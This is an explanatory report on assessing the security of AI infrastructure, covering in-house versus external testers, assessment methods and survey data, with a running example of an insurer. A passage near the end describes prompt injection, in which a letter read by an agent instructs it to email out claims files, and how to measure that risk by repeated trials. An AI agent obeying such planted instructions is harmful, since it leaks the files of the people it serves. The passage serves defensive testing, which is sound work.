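# Who should check the security of AI infrastructure: in-house staff, outside auditors, and the lessons of information security

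## What is AI infrastructure, and what does it mean to check its security?

AI infrastructure is the set of computers, networks, software, accounts, data stores and model files that an organisation uses to train or run an artificial intelligence system. Much of it is the same technology that runs any large website. The unusual parts are racks of specialised processors, very fast links between them, and the files that hold a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Thieves may also want the data that customers send, or to use the processors, which are expensive to rent.

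Checking the security of AI infrastructure means finding out how well it would hold up against people who want to steal from it, spy on it or stop it working. An organisation can use its own staff, hire outsiders, or do both. People who run computer networks have faced the same choice for decades. AI adds some new things to check, and the greater difficulty is that these are spread over several companies.

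### The layers of an AI installation

Processors are the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the AI data centre as similar to a scientific supercomputer, with accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic) packed densely into every server. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Each server also runs firmware, the built-in code that starts the machine, and usually has a small separate controller that lets administrators manage it remotely. The draft lists attacks on both among the threats. An intruder who alters the firmware can keep access even after all the software above it is reinstalled.

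The next part is the fast network between processors. Training a large model requires splitting the work across many processors, sometimes tens of thousands, which must constantly exchange results. Links such as NVLink connect processors within a rack, and InfiniBand connects the racks. These networks commonly let one machine read and write another's memory directly, without involving the other machine's operating system. This is faster, but the traffic generally bypasses any firewall running in that operating system.

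A scheduler decides which job runs on which machines. Many AI clusters use Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, and Kubernetes is increasingly common where jobs run in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs but shares the host machine's operating system. Sharing a machine creates security risks. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which someone escapes a container or virtual machine and reaches the host or neighboring memory.

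Model-serving software loads the weights into the processors and answers requests. It often sits behind a gateway, which routes requests to the right servers, limits how many each user can make and filters some of the content.

The model files and data are mostly in large storage systems, but the weights are also in the processors' own memory while the model runs. Training jobs also save frequent copies of the partly trained model in case a machine fails. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so there can be many copies to protect.

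Every layer relies on accounts and keys. One administrator's password for the scheduler may give access to every machine in the cluster. The top layer consists of agents and the applications people use. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or fetching documents, and it needs its own accounts and keys.

Some of the AI stack is ordinary computing infrastructure. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies note that organisations typically deploy AI systems in their existing IT environment, and that the security practices for that environment apply to the AI too. They recommend that the person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity also be accountable for the AI system's.

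### Who controls which layer

Few organisations control every layer. Microsoft, which sells AI services at several levels of completeness, tells its customers that security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. A company with its own data centre owns the whole stack, while Microsoft still holds a customer that buys everything as a cloud service responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management.

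Applied to the layers above, the rule gives roughly the following split. Contracts move the boundaries, most often in the middle rows.

| Layer | Firm that calls a model over the internet | Firm that runs a model on rented processors | GPU cloud (rents out processors) | Developer of large models with its own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and firmware | Model provider or its cloud | GPU cloud | Itself | Itself |
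| Fast network | Model provider or its cloud | GPU cloud | Itself | Itself |
| Scheduler and containers | Model provider | Split by contract | Itself, up to where the customer takes over | Itself |
| Model-serving software | Model provider | Itself | Customer | Itself |
| Model files and data | Provider for the model; the firm for what it sends | Itself, on the cloud's disks | Customer, on the cloud's disks | Itself |
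| Accounts and keys | Itself, for its own users | Itself, for its own users | Itself for its operators; customer for the customer's users | Itself |
| Applications and agents | Itself | Itself | Customer | Itself, or its customers |

The last column shows the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one tenant, used for training frontier models. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, focuses on this case. Several leading developers instead rent their processors. They leave the processors, firmware and fast network to their cloud supplier, so they are more like the firm in the second column, on a much larger scale.

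A GPU cloud has to manage tenant isolation, the separation that keeps one customer out of another's data and machines, which the other three can mostly leave to their suppliers. In a note republished by Mondaq, lawyers at the US firm Wiley interpret the NIST draft as dividing responsibility for security in shared data centres among operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on what operators must do. That emphasis seems right, because a tenant can secure its own containers but cannot fix a flaw in the machine that runs everyone's.

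A hypothetical insurer has 400 employees, two of whom work on security. It summarises claims using a model whose weights anyone may download, which it runs on 64 processors rented from a GPU cloud.

The insurer is in the second column, so those two people can inspect its serving software, its accounts and the application its claims staff use. They need permission before they can test the cloud company's network by attacking it. The British government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires teams to get a supplier's explicit consent before including its software in a test, and to check that the contract gives that consent. Without consent, the insurer has to rely on the evidence the supplier can provide. A firm that only calls a model over the internet has to rely on such evidence for most of the stack.

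### What each kind of check can establish

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines an assessment as finding out how effectively a system, procedure or person meets specific security objectives. Assessors can test (make the system do something and see what happens), examine (read settings, logs and documents) or interview people. The five kinds of check below combine these methods for different purposes.

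A **vulnerability scan** is an automated search of machines, such as the insurer's, for known flaws and unsafe settings. The scanner identifies the operating system and main programs on each machine and compares them with a database of known vulnerabilities, so it misses any flaw that isn't in the database. A scan run over the network also misses machines that are turned off. Scanners raise false alarms too, which a person with some expertise has to sort out. They also rate flaws one at a time, but Scarfone and colleagues point out that several low-risk flaws may add up to a serious one, in which case a reassuring scan report would be misleading.

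A **penetration test** is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems within a fixed time. The aim is to find out whether someone can get in, and how far. Suppose the insurer's scan found an outdated library in the serving software and an account with more rights than it needs, and marked both as minor. A tester might use the library to get onto the server and the account to read the claims files, which would prove that the two flaws together expose those files.

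A failed attempt to break in reveals much less about a system's security than a successful one. Testers usually have limited time and tend to avoid methods that could bring down live systems, while attackers can take as long as they like and don't mind breaking things. Testing is also less likely than a review of settings and documents to find weak policies and configurations. Because testing is expensive and carries some risk to the systems, Scarfone and colleagues think once a year may be enough, with regular scans in between.

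A **red team** imitates a particular attacker to see whether the defenders notice and respond. (AI companies also use the term for people who try to make a model produce harmful output, which is a different exercise.) Senior managers know about the operation, but the technical staff usually don't. Scarfone and colleagues, who call this covert testing, consider it a better guide to everyday security than an announced test, because staff who don't know about a test behave as they usually do. But covert testers have to move slowly to stay hidden, which costs money, and they normally use the simplest flaws that will get them in, so they may leave most of the installation untested. If the insurer's two security employees are its defenders, they can't also act as the red team, because they would know about the attack in advance.

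An **audit** compares what an organisation does with a stated standard, on the basis of evidence. For example, an auditor might check whether an insurer has removed the accounts of people who left, or whether every firewall rule is still necessary. Reading the policies doesn't show whether anyone followed them, so a serious audit also examines settings and logs. An audit is also limited by its standard. If the standard has no requirement about accelerator firmware, an organisation can pass with firmware that nobody has looked at in years. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas AI installations change all the time through model updates and new data, and they argue for automatic logging wherever the data goes.

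**Certification or attestation** is a formal statement by an outside body about the result of an audit, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. It lets customers who will never see the machines know that an independent party has examined those machines against a standard. It cannot establish more than the audit did, and it covers only the systems and period audited.

Buyers and sellers use these names more loosely than the definitions suggest. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people who sell, buy or regulate such tests, mostly in Britain. They found that practitioners disagreed about how much human review turns a scan into a penetration test, and about whether the label should depend on the tester actually exploiting a flaw. They also found that clients were receiving ambiguous and inconsistent services, and that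 the failures lay mainly before and after the practical testing, in steps such as agreeing the scope and writing the report. The interviews are ten years old and the market may have matured, but a buyer still does better to check what the testers will do, to which systems and for how long, than to rely on the name of the service.

### What the testers know, and where they stand

Penetration tests of the same system can differ greatly depending on what the testers are allowed to see. In black-box testing, as IEEE's *Penetration Testing* defines it, the testers receive only the target's identity. In white-box testing they get full documentation, source code and network diagrams, and many clients also give them accounts on the system. Grey-box testing is anything in between.

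Black-box testing resembles a real attack by a stranger, but testers charge for their time. *Penetration Testing*, advice from Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, points out that a client who withholds information pays testers to discover what it could have told them, and that white-box work often gives better value per hour. If a black-box tester spends four of five days working out how the insurer's cluster fits together, a clean report mostly reflects the one day left to look for flaws. White-box testers will probably find more flaws, but they can't easily tell the insurer how long a stranger would have needed to find the same ones. Full access to the insurer's code and settings also doesn't give them access to the layers that belong to the cloud company.

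Scarfone and colleagues use "external" and "internal" to describe where a test starts, not who employs the tester. An external test starts outside the network's perimeter, usually over the internet. An internal test starts inside, from the position of a dishonest employee or an intruder who has already got past the firewall. The insurer's own staff can therefore run an external test from a rented server, and a consultant with a guest account can run an internal one. If the same people will do both, they should do the external test first, before they learn things that a real outsider would not know.

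### Insiders, outsiders and the reasons for hiring them

An in-house assessment is a security check by the organisation's own employees, and an external assessment is one by people who work for another organisation. In co-sourcing, an in-house team owns the plan and decides what to check, and outside specialists do part of the work. For example, the insurer might scan its own machines every week and hire a firm for ten days a year to attack the cluster.

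One reason to hire outside experts is that in-house staff may lack the skills for the job. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of industrial control systems, which have components that an ordinary security tester may not know how to test safely or well, so the team needs to bring in a specialist. A GPU cluster with its own kind of network is a similar case. The NSA and its partners likewise advise organisations to have outside experts audit and attack an AI system before it goes live, with the stated aim of catching weaknesses that people inside may have overlooked.

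The other reason is to convince somebody else. A customer, a regulator or a board may doubt a clean report from people whose employer benefits from it, however good those people are. They want an independent assessor, meaning one who did not build or run the system and does not profit from it. Conflicts of interest also arise inside organisations. Scarfone and colleagues caution against having one person conduct a formal assessment and also be responsible for fixing what it finds.

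The two reasons call for different kinds of outside help, though people often confuse them. If the insurer lacks skill, it wants a specialist who will work closely with its staff, see everything, and preferably teach them. The report can stay private, and in principle the need can shrink as the staff learn. If the insurer has to satisfy a reinsurer or a large corporate client, it needs an assessor whom that client will believe, a scope the client can inspect, and a document it can show. Training staff doesn't meet that need, because however qualified they become, they still work for the insurer. An outside firm may meet only one of these needs. For example, a well-known auditor may never have worked on a GPU cluster, and a regulator may not be persuaded by the findings of a brilliant freelance tester.

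Jisc makes the same distinction. It advises that an organisation testing only to improve its own network could do the whole job itself, and treats testing to meet a third party's requirements as a separate matter. Even then, using outsiders carries risks beyond the fee. They need access to sensitive systems and learn where the weaknesses are, so Scarfone and colleagues want clients to vet them for skill, experience and integrity, and to hold them responsible for some of the damage if a test goes wrong.

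## How is AI infrastructure tested, and how much of the method comes from ordinary information security?

Testing goes through much the same stages whoever does it. Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though they accept other divisions. They wrote in 2008, long before anyone ran language models on racks of GPUs, but an assessor could still take the insurer's installation through those four stages. The things the assessor examines have changed more than the order of the work.

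### Planning

Planning produces a written assessment plan that lists the systems the testers may touch, those they must leave alone, the methods they may use and the hours they may work. It also gives the network addresses they will work from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. A good plan covers what to do if testers find a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that they stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds. Because an organisation's own policies usually forbid breaking into its computers, a penetration test normally needs rules of engagement, a document that expressly permits the break-in.

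The insurer's plan would cover its model-serving software, its accounts, the claims application and the storage for the claims files. The plan can include the cloud company's equipment only with that company's written consent. If the company refuses, the insurer has to list the processors, the firmware and the fast network as exclusions in the plan, and the report should say so.

The planners also have to decide how much disruption they can accept. Reading documents and settings carries very little risk, scanning carries some, and exploiting flaws carries a lot. A common precaution is to test a duplicate of the live system. Duplicating a web server costs almost nothing, but a second set of 64 processors costs as much to rent as the original. The insurer could rent eight for a weekend, which would be enough to test its serving software, though testers couldn't learn from a small copy how the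 full installation behaves when other customers are using the same equipment. Disruption is a bigger worry for developers who train models. Guo and Tomlinson write that the failure of one machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks, so testers on a training cluster would be wise to do anything risky between runs.

### Discovery

The testers begin by searching the network for machines and open services, then run a vulnerability scan to pick out known flaws. A person testing by hand is much slower but may catch a new or obscure flaw. At the insurer, the testers might find a chat interface that somebody set up for a trial in the spring and never switched off.

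Many questions need more than a scan, so the assessor combines examining, interviewing and testing. NIST's general handbook, SP 800-53A, is a large set of procedures for checking that security controls exist and achieve their purpose. Its fifth revision (NIST, 2022) matches an updated catalogue of controls. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts those procedures for companies that hold sensitive government information, and explains the format with an example about privileged accounts, which have administrator powers.

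The assessor has to determine whether the organisation has defined who may hold privileged accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether the organisation requires them to use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor can examine the access policy, the system's list of privileged accounts and its audit records, interview the administrators, and test the mechanism that is supposed to enforce the limits.

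Suppose the insurer's policy allows three people to hold privileged accounts on its rented machines, but the assessor finds seven accounts on the list. Three of the extra accounts belong to data scientists from the pilot project, who had forgotten about them when the assessor asked. The fourth belongs to a nightly script, and nobody remembers who wrote it. The assessor then logs in as an ordinary user and tries to change a setting reserved for administrators, and the system refuses. To learn all of this, the assessor had to read the records, question staff and test the system.

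Ross and Pillitteri allow two findings for each statement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second doesn't always mean that something is wrong, because the assessor also has to use it when there wasn't enough information to decide. This will happen often to anyone who rents AI infrastructure. For example, if the insurer has no evidence about whether the cloud company wipes a processor's memory before giving it to the next customer, the finding should be "other than satisfied", even though the memory may be clean. Leaving the question out would make the report look better but make it less useful.

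Assessors can fill the gap with evidence from elsewhere. Ross and Pillitteri point out that independent laboratories test many commercial products, and that these laboratories can justify deeper testing than one company's assessor can, because hundreds of thousands of systems may use the same product. Assessors also have to decide how closely to look (depth) and how many things to check (coverage). No specific number is required, but if an assessor checks only two of the insurer's eight servers, readers of the assessment need to know that.

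### Attack

In the attack stage, testers try to use the flaws they have found. If an attempt fails, they move on to another flaw. If it succeeds, they usually know more, so they return to discovery and search again from their new position. Scarfone and colleagues draw this as a loop. Returning to discovery after a successful attack is why penetration tests find combinations of flaws that scans miss.

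In the insurer's case, the testers use the outdated library and the account with too many rights to reach the claims files, as before. From the serving machine they can also see a settings file that contains a key to the cloud company's management console. Nobody could have found that key from outside, and it might let an intruder delete every machine the insurer rents. The plan doesn't cover the console, so the testers don't use the key. They note that it is written to the file on every restart and tell the insurer the same day. Testers should report critical flaws as soon as they find them, without waiting for the final report.

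Testers can stop before a step that would cause damage. To show that an intruder could replace the insurer's model, for example, they only have to prove that the account can write to the folder where the model is stored. They should also log every action, with the time, the tool and the address they used. Machines in a large AI cluster break down so often that one is quite likely to fail during the test for unrelated reasons, and the log can help show that the testers didn't cause the failure.

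### Rating, reporting and retesting

Before writing a report, the testers have to remove false alarms, rate the remaining findings and work out what caused them. Ratings usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a known flaw from 0 to 10. NIST's National Vulnerability Database publishes these scores, but they describe the flaw in general, not what it exposes in a particular system. The flaw in the insurer's library might score 5, and the account would have no score because it is a mistake in one company's settings that no database lists. Together they expose every claims file, so the testers should rate the combination as high and explain why.

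Besides a number, a useful finding should therefore name the machines, describe the evidence (perhaps a screenshot of a dummy file that the insurer planted for the purpose), state what an intruder could do, recommend a fix and identify the cause. Updating the library takes an hour, but if nobody added the rented servers to the automatic updates that cover the insurer's office computers, another library will be out of date within weeks. Scarfone and colleagues list poor patch management, inconsistent settings on similar systems and inadequate training among the common root causes.

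The organisation then makes a plan of action, with a task, an owner and a date for each fix. It tries each fix on a test system before applying it to the live one. This testing is worth some extra time on an AI system, because a new driver or serving library can change the model's speed and sometimes its answers.

Retesting shows whether fixes worked only if the testers repeat the original test exactly, because a different test may pass for reasons unrelated to the fix. Some organisations instead ask the responsible employee to sign a statement that the work is done, which is cheaper but, as Scarfone and colleagues warn, risky. Staff sometimes tighten settings for a test and loosen them afterwards, and occasional unannounced checks help with this.

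### The classic checks and their AI counterparts

Most of the insurer's findings so far could have been made at a company that has never used AI. The table lists eight standard checks and what each must include on an AI installation.

| Check | On an ordinary system | On an AI installation, also |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Does the list of machines and programs match what is on the network? | Model files and every saved copy, training data, agents, trial interfaces |
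| Access control | Who can log in, and what can they do? | Who can copy the weights or submit jobs, and what each agent may do |
| Patching | Do any programs have known flaws? | Processor drivers, serving software, firmware of accelerators and management controllers |
| Network separation | Can one part of the network reach another that it shouldn't? | The fast network between processors, and the separate network for remote management |
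| Secrets | Are there passwords or keys in files and code? | Keys in notebooks, container images and agent settings, including keys to paid models |
| Supply chain | Where did the software come from, and has anyone altered it? | Downloaded models and datasets, with a record of their origin |
| Logging | Do the logs show who did what, and does anyone read them? | Requests and responses, reads of model files, actions by agents |
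| Incident response | Does the organisation have a plan, and has it practised? | How to withdraw a tampered model, respond to stolen weights or cut off an agent |

The questions in the middle column apply to AI almost unchanged, and the right-hand column mostly adds more things to check. Official guidance is developing in the same way. NIST has drafted a Cyber AI Profile for managing cybersecurity risks around AI, and the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq translate it into practical steps that would be familiar to a security manager, such as updating asset inventories, extending supply-chain checks to the origin and integrity of data, and adjusting response plans for attacks that AI speeds up.

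Extending ordinary security methods to AI still takes work. An insurer that inventories its laptops every quarter may not know how many copies of a model its data scientists have made, and it can't protect or delete copies it doesn't know about.

### What is new or harder

Some objects in the right-hand column, such as shared processors, need more than an extra item on a checklist. Cloud providers may split a single accelerator between several customers to keep expensive chips busy. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears the chip's memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. They also cite research showing that attackers can ruin a model's accuracy by adapting Rowhammer to GPUs. This technique corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it.

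Testers have long checked whether one customer of a shared computer can see another's data, and the same check applies to AI infrastructure. With the cloud provider's permission, someone with two customer accounts can test whether anything crosses from one to the other. But there are fewer tools for accelerators, and monitoring on them is often poor. A negative result is also weaker evidence than usual, because some leaks are indirect. An attacker may learn something just from how long another customer's work takes. Outside researchers have found failures of isolation between customers in commercial AI services.

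A conventional scan covers the ordinary network but not the fast one, where traffic bypasses the usual firewalls. An assessor has to examine the settings of the fast network's switches to see which machines can reach which, and then try to connect from a machine that shouldn't have access. Some developers now spread one training run over several data centres. According to Guo and Tomlinson, this exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic, so the assessment has to cover the long-distance lines too.

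Opening a model file in some common formats can run whatever instructions its maker put inside, so downloading a model from a stranger is more like installing a program than opening a spreadsheet. The checks are similar to those for suspicious email attachments: scanning the file, opening it first on an isolated machine, and preferring formats that can hold only numbers. Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. The insurer downloaded its model, so it should know exactly which file it took and from whom.

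A model file without any code can still be a problem, because someone may have trained the model to misbehave, and a scan for malicious code won't detect that. An assessor can confirm that the insurer's file is identical to the one the model's maker published, which shows where the model came from but not that it is harmless.

In many penetration tests the goal is administrator control of the network, but someone stealing model weights needs only to read one set of files, which a fair number of engineers and programs have to read for their daily work. Size alone does not protect the files. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the data centre caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the copy takes about three hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice.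 Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on outgoing traffic among the measures for high-security sites. A tester can check such a limit by sending out a large file of random numbers and seeing whether the cap holds and an alarm goes off.

An attacker can also steal much of a model's value without touching its files. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model huge numbers of ordinary questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. This doesn't require a flaw in the infrastructure, so a penetration test of the servers won't reveal the risk. The defence depends on logging requests and spotting unusual patterns.

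How much this matters depends on the organisation. The insurer's model is free for anyone to download, so there is little reason to steal it. But if the insurer trains the model further on its own claims, the new weights may contain traces of customers' medical details, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it is hard to prove a model has not memorised sensitive information. The weights would then need the same protection as the claims files, and the assessment plan would have to change.

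Agents are even harder to test. Guo and Tomlinson count them as insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because they act on their own with legitimate access. Their particular weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Suppose the insurer gives an agent access to the claims files and to outgoing email. Any letter the agent reads from a stranger could contain an instruction to send a file somewhere. In some respects the agent is like an employee who trusts every letter. The assessor can list what the agent is able to do and ask whether it needs each permission, as for a person. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend human approval for critical actions, and the assessor can check whether the approval step works or whether staff click through it. The only way to find out whether the agent will obey a planted instruction is to try a harmless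 one.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same planted instruction can fool an agent on one attempt and fail on the next. One successful attempt is usually enough to confirm an ordinary security flaw, but here the tester has to estimate how often an attack works. If a planted instruction works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an instruction that works 2% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about two times in three, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. It takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

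A retest also has to use the same model version and settings, and enough attempts, or a lucky streak will look like a successful fix. Even 149 failed attempts in a row show only that this particular instruction probably works less than 2% of the time, and an attacker can write a different one. An instruction that works 1% of the time would still succeed about ten times a day if the agent read a thousand letters containing it.

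Faulty chips add a little more uncertainty. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective processor returns a wrong result without any error message. Someone investigating strange behaviour on a big cluster may have to consider an attack, a broken chip and ordinary randomness.

### What goes wrong in practice

Incident records are one way to find out how much the unusual risks matter compared with the ordinary ones. Grosse and colleagues collected 32 AI security incidents in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) and found that many came from neglect of established security practice. The collection is small and now rather old, and it can't give the true proportions of different attacks because victims publish only some of what they discover.

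The cases that Guo and Tomlinson cite in their 2026 draft support a similar conclusion. In December 2022, attackers targeted users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, through a malicious package that the library depended on. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub to reach people who build AI applications. Both attacks targeted AI developers through the software supply chain, a familiar problem for any company that uses open-source code.

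The security company Intruder ran a more recent scan in 2026 and described it in an article for The Hacker News. It used public records of website certificates to find just over two million hosts with about a million exposed services. Many required no login because the software's makers had left authentication off by default. Intruder also sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a connected model and were running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. About 1,600 of them, or 31%, replied without requiring a login. Many were passing requests on to paid commercial models, presumably at the owner's expense.

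Intruder also found more than 90 open installations of platforms for building agents, in sectors including government and finance. One of these platforms hid the stored passwords from visitors, but they could still have used the tools that the passwords unlocked. When Intruder's staff installed some of the software in a laboratory, they found fixed passwords in the setup examples and programs running with full administrator rights. Within a couple of days, they also found a flaw in one popular project that let them run their own code.

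Intruder sells this kind of scanning, and the article ends by recommending its product. Intruder claims that AI infrastructure was more vulnerable than any other software it had investigated, but it gives no overall flaw rate and no figures for other software, so readers can't check the claim. The sample also leaves out installations behind a firewall, which are probably better run. The Ollama figure is more convincing because anyone could repeat the experiment, although a few of those servers may have been open on purpose. At the least, it shows that well over a thousand owners had failed one of the most basic checks in the table.

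### Where ordinary security is enough, and where it isn't

This evidence supports the view that AI security is mostly ordinary security, and official practice partly supports it too. NIST is preparing AI "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its existing catalogue of security controls for federal systems. But *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) quotes the agency's concept paper as saying that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software", such as threats to the integrity of models and training data.

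Those who want separate methods argue that the existing standards assume a different kind of facility. The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, to find where their assumptions about architecture, enforcement points and visibility fail in AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that there are no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for the security of these sites. Their draft analyses threats and suggests remedies, but it doesn't yet fill the gap because it gives no test steps and leaves the buildings, power and cooling to separate work. They plan to build on NIST's security guidance for scientific supercomputers, so even the specialised methods would derive from existing guidance.

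The incident record is also weaker evidence for the ordinary view than it seems. Criminals use the easiest way in, and as long as thousands of servers require no login, few will bother attacking firmware. An intruder who copied weights through a compromised management controller might leave no trace, so the theft would never appear in an incident database. Incident counts probably miss the risks that are hardest to test for most often.

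Much of the disagreement disappears when each layer is considered separately, along with the kind of attacker each organisation expects. For accounts, keys, storage and most of the serving software, the view that this is ordinary security testing is almost entirely right. A competent tester who has never seen a GPU could find the insurer's forgotten chat interface, extra administrators and exposed key, which a criminal would look for first. Testing the scheduler and the containers requires knowledge of those products, but security testers have worked on both for years.

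Tests of processors, firmware and the high-speed network have the same aims as ordinary security tests, but the necessary tools, standards and access are often missing. This matters most to GPU clouds, whose business depends on keeping customers isolated from one another, and to developers whose model weights might interest a foreign government.

An ordinary access review can show whether an agent has too many permissions. Removing the agent's email permission stops the insurer's files from leaking by email, however easily the model is tricked. Measuring how easily the model is tricked takes repeated trials and some statistics, which few penetration testers had to learn before.

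## What can in-house staff do, and where do they fall short?

A trained employee can make most of the checks described so far. At the insurer, such an employee could scan the rented servers, compare the list of administrators with the policy, search the settings files for keys and send an agent 149 harmless test instructions. But many organisations employ nobody with that training. Organisations that do must still decide how far to trust the results, because the people checking the systems have often set them up.

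### Who does the checking now

The best figures on current practice come from Britain, though they cover cybersecurity in general, with a few questions about AI. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs with the Home Office, the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. In the previous twelve months, 18% had carried out a cybersecurity vulnerability audit and 13% a penetration test. Ipsos didn't define an audit for them, so some of these audits may have been little more than a scan.

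Of the firms that carried out audits, 28% used only their own staff, 39% used only an outside contractor and 28% used both. That means employees took part in an audit at about one business in ten. The pattern changes with size:

| Size of business | Has an outside cybersecurity provider | Most common way of doing audits, among firms that did them |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 44% | Contractor only (36%) |
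| Small (10 to 49) | 64% | Contractor only (47%) |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 70% | Contractor only (44%) |
| Large (250 or more) | 42% | Own staff and contractor (57%) |

DSIT suggests that large businesses rely more on their own experts, while the smallest perhaps can't afford specialists. In micro businesses, the owner, the chief executive or another manager is usually in charge of cybersecurity, and only 3% have someone in an IT job looking after it. The insurer has 400 employees, so it counts as a large business, and large businesses usually combine employees and contractors. But the 57% figure for large businesses could easily be ten points out in either direction, because Ipsos spoke to only 155 of them and not all had done an audit.

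The survey doesn't show whether employees or contractors carry out penetration tests. According to the questionnaire DSIT published, Ipsos asked that only about audits. In longer interviews, some firms described managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT) leading penetration tests for their clients. A provider that tests a network it also runs isn't independent, even though it is a separate company.

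DSIT's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five* followed the same medium and large businesses and richer charities over several years. In 2025, 60% of the businesses had done a vulnerability audit in the past year. DSIT warns against comparing the two surveys, because the questions differ. DSIT recorded gains in auditing of 34% and losses of 27% between one interview and the next, so many firms stopped doing audits while others started. Organisations that had suffered an incident were more likely to have started. DSIT sees this as part of a habit of reacting to trouble after it happens. That is plausible, but a firm that begins to audit will also notice incidents it would otherwise have missed.

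There is less information about AI. In the Breaches Survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices to manage the risks. DSIT says another 38% of the businesses using or considering AI planned to introduce such practices within a year, but the answer Ipsos offered them was only that they "may" do so.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives much more positive figures. It puts the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools at 64%, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once. Roughly a third of organisations have no process.

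The two surveys reached very different people. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the Forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, academics, and security leaders from government and civil society in 92 countries. DSIT weights its results to match a business population in which four in five firms have fewer than ten employees. The surveys also asked different questions, neither of them about infrastructure, and a company that reads a chatbot's privacy terms before buying it could truthfully answer yes to both. The Forum's 27-point rise in a year probably reflects a real change among large organisations, if similar people answered both times, but it doesn't measure how many firms have looked at their AI servers.

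### What insiders do well

In-house staff already know what a black-box tester spends days learning. If a nightly script uses an unexplained administrator account, an outside tester can only write it down, while an employee can ask colleagues about it or disable the account for one night and see whose report is missing in the morning.

Employees can also check far more often. Suppose a data scientist exposes a chat interface to the internet on a random day. If the insurer's only check is a yearly test, the interface will stay exposed for six months on average, and for nearly a year in the worst case. A weekly scan cuts the average to three and a half days. The average wait is half the interval between checks, so hiring a better tester for the yearly visit would not shorten it. These averages apply only to flaws that the checks can detect.

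In-house checking can also expose secrets to fewer people. The employee who checks the claims storage could probably read it already, whereas an outside tester needs new access. For a developer with valuable weights, each additional person with access is someone else a thief can bribe, trick or impersonate. But employees can be bribed too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, and its agenda includes vetting personnel who have access to sensitive AI capabilities.

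Finally, in-house staff are still there after the report is delivered. A contractor can recommend adding the rented servers to the automatic updates, but an employee can add them, notice later if someone removes them, and add them back.

This last advantage depends on whether managers listen and pay for repairs. One person interviewed for the Breaches Survey, at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm, had pointed out before a new customer database went live that it didn't support multi-factor authentication. The firm adopted it anyway. Someone at a small professional firm said of the directors that "they just want to tell clients we are secure". Only 31% of businesses have a board member responsible for cybersecurity, though 68% of large ones do.

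### Which skills are missing

Britain has only a small shortage of security workers by the official count. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2024 the cybersecurity workforce was about 143,000 and the gap about 3,800, less than 3% of that number. Yet Cyber Exchange's *DSIT Publishes Latest Insights on UK Cyber Security Skills* reports that the same research found 49% of businesses struggle with basic tasks such as setting up a firewall, and 30% have gaps in advanced skills such as penetration testing. Both findings can be true if specialists work mostly for security companies and large employers, because an ordinary firm may have no one who can do penetration testing and still have no vacancy for a tester.

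Industry sources give a similar account, but with less detail and more commercial interest in the subject. ISC2, a professional body that sells certifications to security staff, reported in its 2025 workforce study that employers can't find all the skills they need, and that demand is growing for cloud security, incident response and AI-related security. The Irish Times' *The evolving cyber workforce and the gap between skills and demand* (2026) summarises the study in an advertiser-supported special report. The World Economic Forum reports a higher figure, with 54% of organisations citing insufficient knowledge or skills, but that figure is about using AI to defend networks, so it isn't direct evidence of whether those organisations could secure an AI cluster.

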